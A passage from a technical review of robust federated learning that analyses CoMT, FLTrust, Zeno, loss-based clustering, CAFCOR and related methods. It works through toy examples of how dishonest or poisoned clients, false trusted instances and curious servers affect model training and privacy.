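If both copies are at 0.9 and the four honest changes sum to zero, a false change of −19.5 moves $\tilde\theta$ to −3. The server then adds $\tilde\theta - \tau$ to $u$, lowering $u$ by 3.9. The honest clients adjust their data towards $\tilde\theta + u$, which has now fallen by 7.8, so in the next round they start altering their examples to fit the false value.

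In the 2019 version, a dishonest client can also crowd out the other clients' examples, because the server ranks all the clients' example weights together and keeps the largest. If five clients have 100 examples each and the server keeps 275, a client that reports huge weights gets all 100 of its examples selected, which leaves the other four with about 44 places each instead of 55. The 2020 version avoids this by applying a fixed threshold to each client's weights.

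Honest clients have one good defence, which is to test the finished model on their own trusted instances. Han and Zhang's algorithm doesn't include this check. It would immediately catch a model of −3 where the right value is near 1. In the SUSY test with the fewest trusted instances, each client held ten, and the data have 18 features. The model could therefore change in at least eight independent directions without affecting one client's results, but four honest clients with 40 instances between them would normally notice any large change. The check becomes weaker as models grow, and it can't identify who caused the damage.

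### False trusted instances

A client can also do great damage by supplying wrong trusted instances, even if it runs the training program correctly. CoMT gives all trusted instances the same weight, $\lambda_t$, so a wrong one counts as much as a correct one.

Take again the six examples with $x = 1$, four wrongly labelled −1 and two correctly labelled +1, with $\lambda_w = 1$ and $\lambda_t = 10$. If the clients leave their data unchanged and $\lambda_\alpha$ is zero, the best model satisfies

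$$7w + 2 + 120 \sum_j (w - \tilde y_j) = 0$$

where $\tilde y_j$ are the labels of the trusted instances. One correct trusted instance with label +1 gives 0.93. A dishonest client now adds one false example, either to its ordinary training data or to its trusted instances:

| Model $w$ after adding a false example | Label −1 | Label −50 |
|---|---|---|
| As ordinary training data | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| As a trusted instance | −0.01 | −23.8 |

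The false example does little harm as ordinary data, because the correct trusted instance keeps the model from moving far. If the client reports it as a trusted instance, it cancels the correct one when its label is −1, and it can move the model as far as the client likes if the server accepts any number as a label. CoMT puts a heavy weight on each trusted instance, which makes it effective with very few of them but also makes each false one very damaging.

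A client may also report false trusted instances by mistake. An expert may misread a scan, or verify examples with the same miscalibrated instrument that produced them. *Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources* (2021) objects to methods of this kind, including Han and Zhang's, because there is usually no guarantee that the trusted clients and samples are credible. CoMT lacks DUTI's confidence levels and human check, which offer some protection against such mistakes.

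Using absolute instead of squared error on trusted instances would limit the effect of an extreme label. The model would then tend to fit the majority of the trusted instances, so correct ones would have to outnumber false ones.

### Could robust rules protect CoMT?

The server could replace its sum and average with robust rules. The average looks easier to replace, since every client proposes a change to the same vector, $\tilde\theta$, but a coordinate-wise median can remove the trusted instances' influence on the model. Han and Zhang do not require every client to hold trusted instances, and a client without any proposes moving $\tilde\theta$ to $\tau - u$. If three of five clients have none, they all propose this same change, and the median returns it. To avoid this, the server would have to take the median only over clients that hold trusted instances, and most of those would have to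 be honest.

The sum is harder to replace because each client sends a different share of one model, not its own estimate of the model. Suppose five honest clients each hold one example with $x = 1$, their labels are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and $\lambda_w = 1$. Ridge regression gives a model of 1.5, and the clients' contributions are −1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 4.5. Replacing their sum with five times their median gives −2.5, which has the wrong sign.

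However, the clients would respond to the new value, and if the server kept using the median, this example would settle at 0.83, the model that five labels of 1 would give. This is a sensible robust answer. The median works here because, in plain ridge regression, a client that has fully adjusted its weights to the current model sends the negative of its gradient, and robust rules are known to work on gradients.

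Extending this to CoMT would require a proof that training still converges when the model is no longer the weighted sum of examples that the dual form depends on. The proof would also have to bound how much honest contributions can differ when clients alter their data, respond to $u$ and hold unequal numbers of trusted instances. Any such guarantee would probably weaken as honest clients differ more, as it does in Farhadkhani and colleagues' error formula. In Han and Zhang's feature tests, each client's noise had its own offset, so even honest contributions could differ widely, and a robust rule would be least reliable in the conditions they designed CoMT for.

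### When wrong labels are the only fault

The more damage a Byzantine client can do compared with a poisoned one, the more protection a federation loses by assuming that clients follow the procedure. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies clients that have wrong labels but compute their updates correctly, and finds that plain averaging can be a better choice than robust aggregators for such clients.

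Their argument starts from the fact that if $f$ of $K$ clients have wrong labels and their gradients all lie within a distance $A$ of the honest clients' average, the average over all clients lies within $(f/K)A$ of it. $A$ has no limit for a Byzantine client, but it does for a poisoned client in classification. In softmax regression, a linear method for several classes, each example's gradient is its features multiplied by the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. Changing the label changes only this difference, whose entries always lie between −1 and 1.

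Robust rules have an error that depends instead on $\xi$, the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. Peng and colleagues say that a rule has contraction constant $\rho$ if its result always lies within $\rho$ times the largest honest deviation from the honest average. No rule can have a $\rho$ below the smaller of $f/(K-2f)$ and 1. After long training with client momentum, the average squared gradient is at most proportional to

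$$\left(\frac{f}{K}\right)^2 A^2 \;\text{ for the mean}, \qquad \rho^2 \xi^2 \;\text{ for a robust rule}$$

with the same constant in both cases. The proofs require a smooth error surface but not a bowl-shaped one.

When clients have similar data, $\xi$ is small and the robust rule has the better guarantee. When each honest client holds only one class and no two share a class, $\xi$ is about as large as $A$, because a client that has only ever seen sevens already looks as unusual as one with wrong labels. The table shows the multiples of $\xi^2$ in the guarantees for ten clients if $A = \xi$, leaving out the common constant:

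| | 1 faulty client | 4 faulty clients |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Lowest possible for a robust rule | 0.016 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, large model | 1.3 | 216 |

These are upper limits, and a robust rule's error may be far below its limit in practice. But Peng and colleagues also prove that no method that treats all clients alike can guarantee an error of a lower order than $(f/K)^2 \min(A^2, \xi^2)$. The mean therefore has the best possible order whenever $A$ is no larger than about $\xi$. Its guarantee holds even when most clients are poisoned, but the error it allows is then large.

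This result is compatible with Farhadkhani and colleagues' conclusion that protection against Byzantine clients is not excessive when bad data is the only concern. They allowed poisoned clients to hold any data, which can make $A$ as large as an attacker wants. Peng and colleagues' limit on $A$ depends on clean features and class labels, so it does not carry over to the ridge regression in CoMT, where a wrong target value can be any number and the gradient grows with it.

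Their experiments used ten clients, one of which had wrong labels. That client either changed each digit label $b$ to $9 - b$ or used the label to which the current model gave the lowest probability. With softmax regression on handwritten digits, the mean did clearly worse than the robust rules when clients had similar data, and two of the robust rules did best when the data were split moderately unevenly. The mean did best when each client held only one class, and this was also true for a small neural network on the digits and a larger one on CIFAR-10 photographs.

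In the single-class tests, every method did worse than training without an attack. With ten clients and ten classes, the faulty client held every example of its class, so no aggregation rule could have learned that class correctly. Other tests varied how unevenly the data was split and what share of the faulty client's labels were flipped. In the most uneven split, the mean performed best at every share, even when no labels were flipped, so part of its advantage comes from keeping honest clients' unusual updates.

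Peng and colleagues recommend the mean if the data are uneven enough or the harm from wrong labels is comparable to the differences between honest clients. A server would also need to be confident that no client can send a false update.

### What arbitrary updates add

In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) compared how poisoned and Byzantine clients affect generalisation under the same robust rule. Generalisation here means the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on new cases. Their measure is uniform stability, the most that the final model's error on any case can change if one honest client replaces a single training example. A model that depends heavily on single examples may do much worse on new data than in training.

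The rule they studied, SMEA, averages the $K - f$ updates that agree most closely. For bowl-shaped errors whose gradients never exceed length $C$, with step size $\eta$, $T$ rounds and $m$ examples per client, they prove that poisoned clients can make this change at most

$$2\eta C^2 T \left( \frac{f}{K-f} + \frac{1}{(K-f)\,m} \right)$$

and that this limit has the right order. For Byzantine clients, when $f$ is at least a third of $K$, they construct cases in which the change is at least proportional to

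$$\eta C^2 T \sqrt{\frac{f}{K-2f}}$$

When five of 15 clients are faulty, the terms that depend on $f$ are 0.5 for poisoning and 1 for Byzantine faults. When seven are faulty, they are 0.88 and 2.65. The gap keeps widening in larger federations as the faulty share approaches one half.

An example with three clients shows where the difference comes from. Let $C = 1$, so that no honestly computed gradient can exceed 1 in size. Two honest clients have gradients of 0 and −1, and a poisoned one has 0.99. SMEA averages the closest pair, 0 and 0.99, and returns 0.495. If changing one of the first client's 100 examples moves that client's gradient to −0.01, the closest pair becomes −0.01 and −1, and SMEA returns −0.505, which reverses the direction of training.

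A Byzantine client can move the result further than a poisoned one can. If the honest gradients are 1 and −1, it can send 2. The closest pair is then 1 and 2, and SMEA returns 1.5, which no average of permitted gradients could reach. The Byzantine client can also watch the other clients' messages and change its behaviour when one example changes. If the first gradient falls from 1 to 0.99, the Byzantine client instead sends an enormous number. SMEA discards it and averages the honest pair, which gives −0.005. The result has moved by about 1.5, compared with 1 under poisoning. A poisoned client can't do this because it commits to a dataset before training starts and has to send that dataset's gradient.

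Farhadkhani and colleagues found errors of the same order for both kinds of fault because they asked how closely training approaches the best model, which depends on how accurately each step follows the direction that reduces the loss. They also assumed that clients get fresh examples in every round, while Boudou and colleagues assumed that clients reuse a fixed dataset.

The evidence for the gap is less complete when fewer than a third of the clients are faulty, because Boudou and colleagues have no matching lower bound there. In their simulation with 15 clients, the Byzantine attack caused more error than the worst poisoning for every number of faulty clients from one to seven. But they built the data to match the worst case in their proofs, so the size of the gap on ordinary data remains unclear. Poisoning can still do harm. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient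 Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, found that strong poisoning can approach the harm of arbitrary updates even in neural networks, though it is less effective overall.

Boudou and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs to reduce Byzantine clients to poisoned ones. A client can prove that its update follows from data it committed to at the start, and that these data lie in a permitted range, without revealing them. For CoMT, the proof would also have to cover the repairs and example weights. It would then rule out the false contribution of −3.7 and a trusted instance labelled −50, but a false trusted instance labelled −1 would still pass and cancel the correct one.

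### Quality scores that clients compute themselves

Some methods ask clients to measure their own reliability. Reyes-Amezcua, Lopez-Tiro and colleagues (2026), in *FedAgain*, apply this idea to identifying types of kidney stone from images, where hospitals' cameras differ and pictures may suffer from blur, glare or poor light. Each client tests the current shared model on its own validation images and reports the average error, $E_k$. It then trains the model and sends the result. The server measures the distance $D_k$ between the client's new model and the shared one, and computes a trust score:

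$$T_k = \frac{1}{E_k D_k + 0.001}$$

Each client's weight in the average is its score, scaled so that all the weights add up to 1. In the paper's example, one client has an error of 0.25 and a distance of 0.8, which multiply to 0.2. Another has an error of 0.5 and a distance of 0.6, which multiply to 0.3. The first client therefore gets about one and a half times the weight of the second.

When clients report honestly, such scores can be informative. In *Robust Federated Anomaly Detection Using Dual-Signal Autoencoders*, Reyes-Amezcua, Lopez-Tiro and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier version with 20 clients, 30 per cent of which had damaged images. The clean and damaged clients had similar errors and distances in the first round but formed separate groups by the twentieth. The benefit to the model was mixed. Compared with plain averaging, precision (the share of flagged images that were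 abnormal) rose by 14 per cent on one of six sets of images and fell by 3 per cent on another, while accuracy improved by less than 1 per cent on all six.

The 2026 tests used ten clients and seven sets of kidney-stone images. The table gives average accuracy in per cent as both the number of clients with damaged images and the severity of the damage increase:

| Clients with damaged images | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
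|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 75.3 | 69.6 | 68.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 74.0 | 74.7 | 75.1 |
| Bulyan | 76.0 | 73.6 | 64.6 |
| FedAgain | about 75 | 72.7 | 72.9 |

Bulyan is a robust rule that selects updates and then trims them. FedAgain clearly beat plain averaging under heavier damage, but the median did better still, without any reports from clients. The median doesn't require the server to know how many clients are faulty, provided they are a minority, although Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues argue that it does. The numbers also need checking, because the paper gives the same accuracies for plain averaging and the median (75.31 and 73.98) in two tests with different shares of damaged clients and different divisions of the data.

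Although the paper describes its damaged clients as Byzantine, it alters only their training images. The earlier paper's "expert forger" is likewise a client with a permanently blurry camera, whose model becomes expert at reproducing blur. Neither paper tests a client that misreports its error, and the formula offers little protection against one. Suppose nine honest clients each have an error of 0.25 and a distance of 0.8, which gives them a score of about 5. A dishonest client at the same distance that reports an error of 0.01 scores 111 and receives 71 per cent of the total weight, compared with 10 per cent under plain averaging with equal amounts of data. If it reports zero, it scores 1,000 whatever its distance and receives 96 per cent of the weight for any model it sends.

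Honest reports can also lead to bad weights. The shared model will do badly on images from a hospital with rare kinds of stone, and training on those images will move the model a long way. With an error of 0.9 and a distance of 1.5, that hospital would get less than 2 per cent of the weight alongside nine ordinary hospitals. If most hospitals share a systematic error, the shared model will fit their data well, and the one hospital with clean data will score poorly.

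Bhaskar and colleagues' method monitors the training errors that clients report, so it also depends on truthful reporting. A server can measure $D_k$ itself because it holds both models, but it cannot verify $E_k$ without the client's private images. To measure the error itself instead of relying on the client's report, the server would need labelled examples.

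## Who holds the clean data and what the server may see

The third dispute is over what a federation has to trust. A median relies on most clients being honest. CoMT relies on the verified examples that clients supply, and a single false example can ruin its model. Other methods rely on a small clean dataset that the server collects itself, so no client can tamper with it. But the server then has to examine each client's update separately, and an update can reveal private data.

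### Clean data at the server

FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, introduced, needs about 100 clean examples, called the root dataset. In every round, the server trains the current model on them, just as a client would, and obtains its own update $u_0$. It then weights each client's update $u_k$ by how closely the direction agrees with that of $u_0$:

$$T_k = \max\big(0, \cos(u_k, u_0)\big), \qquad u = \frac{1}{\sum_k T_k} \sum_k T_k \, \frac{\|u_0\|}{\|u_k\|} \, u_k$$

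The cosine is 1 for two updates that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. An update that points away from the server's own has a negative cosine and gets no weight. The server also rescales every update to the length of $u_0$, so a client gains nothing by sending a very large update.

Attackers can still push the model sideways. Suppose the server's update $u_0$ is (1, 0), 40 honest clients send the same update, and 60 attackers send updates at 45 degrees to it. Each attacker gets a weight of 0.71, and the combined update is (0.85, 0.36), which still moves the model forward along $u_0$. This is true in general because every update that gets any weight has a positive component along $u_0$.

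Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets against flipped labels, a backdoor attack and two attacks designed to defeat Krum and the trimmed mean. They also built an attack against FLTrust itself, in which the attackers knew every client's update and the server's, and searched for the most harmful directions. When 60 per cent of the clients used this attack on handwritten digits, FLTrust's error rate was 4 per cent, the same as for plain averaging without an attack. The attack on Krum raised Krum's error rate from 10 to 90 per cent.

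The theory behind FLTrust is weaker, so the case for the method rests on its experiments. Cao and colleagues state a bound on the distance from the best model for any number of attackers, but the error term in that bound shrinks only as the root dataset grows, so honest clients' data do not improve the guarantee. The printed theorem also lacks a condition on the step size. For an error surface that curves equally in every direction, the theorem implies that each round brings the model about 13 per cent closer to the best one, even if the steps are so short that the model hardly moves.

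In a large network, honest updates may agree only slightly with an update from 100 examples. If each honest client has a cosine of 0.1 with $u_0$ and attackers who can guess $u_0$ reach 0.71, ten attackers among 100 clients get 44 per cent of the total weight.

### Scoring updates by the error they remove

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, used clean data in a more direct way, by trying out each update. The server draws a few clean examples, measures the model's average error $F_r$ on them before and after applying the update, and computes a score:

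$$\text{Score}(u_k) = F_r(w) - F_r(w - \eta u_k) - \rho \|u_k\|^2$$

The last term penalises long updates. The server discards the $b$ updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest. It has to discard at least as many updates as there are faulty clients, so it needs an upper limit on $f$, but only one client has to be honest.

Xie and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with 8 or 12 of 20 clients made faulty. Some faulty clients had flipped labels. Others sent reversed gradients, and all sent the same vector. With 12 clients sending reversed gradients, Zeno was the only method whose training did not break down, although it learned more slowly than without faults. The server used four clean examples per round.

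Xie and colleagues mistakenly reason that, because their bound does not depend on how much the scores vary, a single example per round would suffice in theory. Their proof treats the drawn examples as independent of the updates that the server keeps, but the server uses those examples to decide which updates to keep.

Attackers could exploit this, as a simple case shows. Suppose the model is one number $w$, half of all examples are best fit by +1 and half by −1, and the error on an example $z$ is $\frac{1}{2}(w - z)^2$. The model is already at its best value, 0, where the average error is 0.5, so the one honest client sends an update of 0. Two attackers send +10 and −10, and the step size is 0.1. If the server draws an example with $z = 1$, the update of −10 moves the model to 1 and removes all the error on that example. With $\rho = 0.0005$, this update scores 0.45, compared with 0 for the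 honest one. The server keeps the attacker's update, and the true average error doubles to 1. If the server draws $z = -1$, it keeps the other attacker's update, and the error doubles in the same way. The theorem rules out any such increase when the honest client's gradient is exact. Scoring on more examples makes the attack harder, and the experiments used simpler faults that did not target this weakness.

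The theory also requires new clean examples in every round, drawn from the same distribution as the training data. At four per round, 1,000 rounds would use 4,000 of them. When clients hold different data, Xie and colleagues assume that the server has the entire dataset. This assumption makes sense if the server is handing out work to volunteers' computers, but it removes the reason for using federated learning.

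### One honest client and an honest server

A more recent method doesn't need to know how many clients are faulty. Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, had the server measure the error of each client's model on clean data:

$$v_k = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(w_k; a_j)$$

Here $a_1, \dots, a_M$ are the server's clean examples. The server sorts the $K$ errors into two groups by 2-means clustering, which starts with the lowest and highest errors as centres and assigns every other error to the nearer centre. It then averages the models in the low-error group. The method needs only an honest server and one honest client.

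They tested it with ten clients, five of them malicious from the fifteenth of 50 rounds. All clients had similar data. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Test | Mean | Median | Multi-Krum | Loss-based clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 67.3 | 66.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
| CIFAR-10, flipped labels | 31.8 | 33.2 | 65.1 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-10, reversed signs | 1.9 | 2.3 | 65.5 | 65.5 |
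| CIFAR-10, added noise | 12.2 | 14.2 | 65.4 | 64.9 |
| Digits, flipped labels | 36.7 | 41.3 | 49.8 | 98.4 |

The benefit of clean data is clearest in the last row, where five clients agree on the right labels and five on the flipped ones. Multi-Krum has no basis for choosing between the two groups, even though it was given the number of attackers, whereas clean data makes it possible to tell which labels are right. On the photographs, Multi-Krum did just as well without clean data.

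Kritharakis and colleagues took the clean dataset from the test images they did not use to measure accuracy. For CIFAR-10, that leaves 5,000 images, as many as each client had for training. They don't report how well a model trained on those 5,000 images alone would do.

Their outline of a guarantee covers a server that keeps only the best model, not one that averages a group. One extreme error can also make the grouping fail. Suppose five honest models have errors near 0.35, four poisoned ones have errors of 2, and the tenth client sends a nonsensical model with an error of 1,000. That model forms a group by itself, and the server averages the other nine, including the four poisoned ones. Kritharakis and colleagues assume that attackers do not coordinate, but a single broken client could cause this by accident.

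### When the clean data do not match the clients' data

A server can obtain clean data only for the cases it knows about. According to Cao and colleagues, FLTrust works as long as the root dataset does not differ too much from the overall training data. If the root data come from general hospitals and the server's update is (1, 1), FLTrust gives a weight of zero to a specialist hospital that sends (−1, 1). Zeno would discard the specialist hospital's update if that update raised the error on common diseases, and loss-based clustering would put the hospital's model in the high-error group.

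Zuo and colleagues tested two of these methods on uneven data with 50 clients, at least half of the total weight belonging to faulty ones. They compared FLTrust and Zeno++, a later version of Zeno, with their own H+, which here used the server's update as its reference. The table gives the best test accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset, attack and faulty share | FLTrust | Zeno++ | H+ with clean data |
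|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random noise, 50% | 45.7 | 46.1 | 67.1 |
| CIFAR-10, random noise, 90% | 46.1 | 8.8 | 52.5 |
| CIFAR-10, reversed signs, 50% | 40.6 | 37.4 | 66.9 |
| CIFAR-10, reversed signs, 90% | 39.9 | 8.8 | 54.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, reversed signs, 50% | 22.9 | 35.6 | 53.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, reversed signs, 90% | 25.5 | 32.8 | 42.7 |

FLTrust's accuracy hardly changed as the faulty share rose from 50 to 90 per cent, so it filtered out the attackers quite well, and most of its shortfall must come from how it treated honest updates. Training lasted only 100 rounds, which put FLTrust at a disadvantage because it limits every update to the length of the server's own. H+ also had an advantage, because it selected exactly as many clients as were honest. When the number selected was off by five, with 20 honest clients, H+'s accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet changed by less than three points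 in the same kind of split.

A mismatch has a different effect in CoMT, which never excludes a client for being unusual. If no trusted instance covers a rare disease, CoMT does not correct errors about that disease, but the specialist hospital still contributes to the model.

### How many examples, and who verifies them

The methods differ widely in the amount of clean data they used:

| Method | Held by | Clean examples in the tests |
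|---|---|---|
| CoMT | Clients | 42 to 2,500, plus a tuning set |
| FLTrust | Server | About 100 |
| Zeno | Server | 4 per round |
| Loss-based clustering | Server | About 5,000 for CIFAR-10 |

If the server holds the clean dataset, verifying it takes the same effort however many clients there are. This suits training on phones, whose owners cannot be expected to check their own data. If the clients hold the clean data, the work grows with the number of clients. For example, 100 clients with ten examples each would have to verify 1,000 examples in total, and each client would need access to an expert.

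Clients can verify the cases that matter to them. Suppose a disease appears in one of every 200 patients overall. A random sample of 100 patients has a 61 per cent chance of containing no cases, and the server would need about 600 examples for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. At a specialist hospital where a quarter of patients have the disease, ten verified records would include two or three cases on average. The hospital can also use these records to check its own scanner, whereas the server's clean images come from other scanners.

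Han and Zhang say that only the total number of trusted instances matters, not which clients hold them. This is true of their objective but not of their printed algorithm, in which the server averages the changes that all clients propose, including clients with no trusted instances. Suppose there are five clients and five identical trusted instances, with $\lambda_t = 10$ and the step parameter $\rho$ at its default of 100. A given error on those instances has 44 per cent less influence on the model if one client holds all five than if each client holds one. A larger $\lambda_t$ could make up for this, but only if someone has the data to tune it.

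Some federations fall between these two arrangements. Kritharakis and colleagues suggest that an honest client with trusted data could act as the server. Zuo and colleagues also consider a server that has no data but knows that certain clients are honest, and uses the average of their updates as its reference. The server then needs no verified examples, but it must rely on all the data those clients hold.

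Researchers rarely explain how their methods would obtain clean data in a working system. Cao and colleagues report one example, in which Google has employees type on its Gboard keyboard to create a root dataset for next-word prediction. Google therefore knows that nobody has poisoned the text. But its employees probably do not write like Gboard's users as a whole, so the dataset may have the kind of mismatch that FLTrust handles badly.

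### What CoMT's server can work out

FLTrust, Zeno and loss-based clustering all require the server to see each client's update. CoMT seems to require less access, but its server still receives each client's vectors before adding them up. Han and Zhang don't account for this when they argue that the server "can barely reverse-engineer the statistical profiles" of the data from the two copies of the model, $\tau$ and $\tilde\theta$. They also give no formal privacy guarantee.

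Those vectors can reveal a good deal. In each round, client $k$ fits its trusted instances and sends the server a change $\Delta_k$. For ridge regression, the printed algorithm gives

$$\tilde\theta + \Delta_k = \left(2\lambda_t \tilde X_k^\top \tilde X_k + \rho I\right)^{-1} \left(2\lambda_t \tilde X_k^\top \tilde Y_k + \rho \, (\tau - u)\right)$$

where $\tilde X_k$ and $\tilde Y_k$ are the features and labels of the client's trusted instances. The server knows everything else in the equation, and $\tau - u$ changes from round to round, so it can solve for the rest.

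Suppose a client has one trusted instance, $x = 3$ and $y = 2$, and again let $\lambda_t = 10$ and $\rho = 100$. The left-hand side is 0.429 when $\tau - u$ is 0 and 0.786 when it is 1. The difference, 0.357, equals $100/(20x^2 + 100)$, so $x^2 = 9$. The first value then gives $xy = 6$. The instance must be either (3, 2) or (−3, −2), and if the server can rule out a negative measurement, it has the exact record.

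With $d$ features, the server generally needs $d + 1$ rounds to decode the contributions from a client's trusted instances. On CPUSMALL, that is 13 of about 2,500 rounds. If the client has many trusted instances, the server can recover only their totals and correlations, but those are the statistical profile that Han and Zhang hoped to protect. The contributions from the training data are harder to decode because the weights and repairs keep changing, but a client with a single training example still sends a multiple of the altered version of that example.

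Ordinary federated training has a similar problem, since a curious server can extract information from gradients. CoMT's vectors are not unusually revealing, but its use of sums does not protect clients if the server can see which client sent each vector.

### How much CoMT sends

Han and Zhang give the amount of communication per round as $O(Kd + nd)$, for $K$ clients, $d$ features and $n$ training examples. The $nd$ term cannot be right, because it is the size of the entire training set, which CoMT is supposed to keep on the clients.

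In the printed algorithm, each client sends two vectors of length $d$ per round and receives three, so total communication is $5Kd$ numbers, or $O(Kd)$. For IJCNN, with five clients and 22 features, that is 550 numbers per round. With the $nd$ term, it would be about 660,000. That term probably describes computation, since every client processes all its examples in each round.

Over the roughly 1,200 rounds that IJCNN took in 2019, however, these small messages would total about 660,000 numbers, as many as the training features contain. CoMT therefore saves no bandwidth compared with sending the data to the server once. The reason to use it is that clients cannot or will not share their data.

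### Showing the server only a sum

Secure aggregation would give CoMT's server only the sum of the clients' messages, which is what Han and Zhang assume it has. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its message and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose clients A, B and C hold 2, 3 and 5. A and B agree on 40, A and C on −7, and B and C on 12, and the first of each pair adds the number. A sends $2 + 40 - 7 = 35$, B sends $3 - 40 + 12 = -25$, and C sends $5 + 7 - 12 = 0$. Each message reveals nothing useful on its own, but the three still add up to 10. Real systems use remainders after division by a large number, so that every masked value is equally likely.

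This fits CoMT well in principle, because the server uses the clients' vectors only to compute a sum and an average. The calculation that recovered a trusted instance would then give the server only a combination of all the clients' data. Neither of Han and Zhang's papers tests this. The 2019 version would need to change, because its server ranks the weights of individual examples.

Secure aggregation also hides dishonest clients. If a client sent a false contribution of −3.7, the server would see only the sum and could not trace the false value to that client. Clients could still test the finished model on their own trusted instances, since this doesn't require seeing the separate contributions.

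Most other defences, including Krum, the median, FLTrust and Zeno, need each client's update separately. Cryptographic methods can compute such rules on hidden data, but Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) note in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* that medians and nearest neighbours often require a lot of computation, while averages require little. A federation that uses secure aggregation for privacy is therefore hard to defend against Byzantine clients.

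### Noise that cancels

Allouah and colleagues' method, CAFCOR, avoids this conflict by hiding updates less completely. It uses differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about a client from the messages. Changing a client's whole dataset can change the probability of any set of messages by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy.

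Before training, every pair of clients exchanges a secret seed for generating random numbers. Each round then works as follows:

1. Every client computes its gradient and shortens it if it exceeds a set length.
2. It adds one portion of noise for each other client, generated from their shared seed. The other client subtracts the same noise. It also adds a portion of its own that nobody cancels.
3. It updates its momentum with the noisy gradient and sends the result to the server.
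4. The server combines the messages with a robust rule called CAF.

Suppose there are 100 clients and each portion of noise has a variance of 1. Each message contains 99 shared portions and one private one, for a total noise variance of 100. Averaging the messages cancels the shared noise and leaves a variance of 0.01. If each client instead added independent noise with a variance of 100, the noise in the average would have a variance of 1, a hundred times as much.

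Less of the noise cancels when some clients are malicious. If ten of the 100 are malicious and the server removes their messages, each honest client is left with ten shared portions of noise that nothing cancels. The variance of the average is then $(10 + 1)/90$, or about 0.12, which is still only about an eighth of the variance with independent noise.

Like the rule in Cronus, CAF looks for outliers along the direction of greatest variation, but it reduces their weight instead of discarding them. It repeats this until the total weight falls below $K - 2f$, then returns the weighted average from the step where the greatest variation was smallest. CAF requires an upper limit on $f$, which must be less than half of $K$, but unlike earlier filters of this kind, it works without information about how much honest messages vary.

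The choice of rule matters because privacy noise affects every parameter. For bowl-shaped errors and a model with $d$ parameters, Allouah and colleagues prove that the main error due to privacy is proportional to

$$\frac{(f+1)\,d}{K^2 \varepsilon^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors. With a fully trusted server, the best possible method has $1$ in place of $f + 1$, and without shared seeds it has $K$. For 100 clients, five of them malicious, CAFCOR's factor is 6, compared with 1 and 100. With the trimmed mean instead of CAF, the guaranteed error is about $K$ times as large. A separate error from differences between honest clients remains, as it does for other robust rules.

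In experiments with 100 clients, five of them malicious, CAFCOR reached 83 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits and 72 per cent on pictures of clothing. This equalled the accuracy of ordinary training with a trusted server and no attackers. Without shared seeds, ordinary training reached only about 30 per cent. If the malicious clients gave their seeds to the server, accuracy on the digits fell by eight percentage points.

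The formal privacy guarantee in these tests rules out almost nothing, because the values of $\varepsilon$ were between 26 and 40, and $e^{26.4}$ is about 300 billion. The noise may still stop practical attacks, but Allouah and colleagues did not test any. All honest clients had similar data in this comparison. CAFCOR also assumes that the server follows the procedure, even if it tries to infer private data from what it receives.

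CAFCOR requires an honest majority but no verified examples, so it solves a different problem from CoMT. Its noise would not help a federation in which most of the data is corrupted.

### Finding bad records under encryption

An earlier paper, *Enabling SQL-based Training Data Debugging for Federated Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2021), tried to find errors in training data while keeping the data secret. It considered two organisations that hold different facts about the same people and may not see each other's records, such as a bank that knows their deposits and a lender that knows their incomes.

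The system starts from a complaint about the model's overall results. An analyst at the lender might find that the model rejects half of all wealthy applicants and state that the figure should be zero. The system uses this complaint in place of DUTI's trusted instances. It estimates how much deleting each training record would move the figure toward zero, removes the records with the largest estimated effect, and retrains the model.

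Liu and colleagues first built FedRain, which performs these calculations with homomorphic encryption, a technique for adding encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each addition takes 100 to 1,000 times as long as an ordinary one. FedRain also becomes insecure if training goes on too long, because every round gives one party more equations about the other's data. With 1,000 records and ten features, the limit is about ten rounds, which is too few to train most models.

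Their second system, Frog, lets each organisation train a small model on its own features. It multiplies each of the two models' outputs by a secret number, then adds the results. Training then requires no encryption. On 442 diabetes records, 1,000 rounds took 9 seconds with Frog and 158 seconds with FedRain.

To test the repairs, Liu and colleagues changed some positive labels to negative and used the true number of positives as the complaint. With 30 per cent of the diabetes records corrupted, Frog raised the F1 score from 0.73 to 0.82, compared with 0.85 for clean data. With 50 per cent of a breast cancer dataset corrupted, Frog raised the score from 0.56 to 0.83, compared with 0.87 for clean data. FedRain stayed at 0.17 on the breast cancer dataset because it could not train for long enough.

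The errors all went in one direction, so a complaint about a total could detect them. If equal numbers of positive and negative labels were wrong, the total might look right, leaving nothing to complain about. A mistaken complaint would also lead Frog to delete correct records.

Frog's privacy standard is weak too. Liu and colleagues call a procedure secure if infinitely many different private inputs are consistent with what the other party sees. But there are infinitely many numbers between 36.9 and 37.1, so a procedure could reveal a patient's temperature almost exactly and still count as secure. Both organisations must also follow the procedure honestly, as CoMT's clients must.
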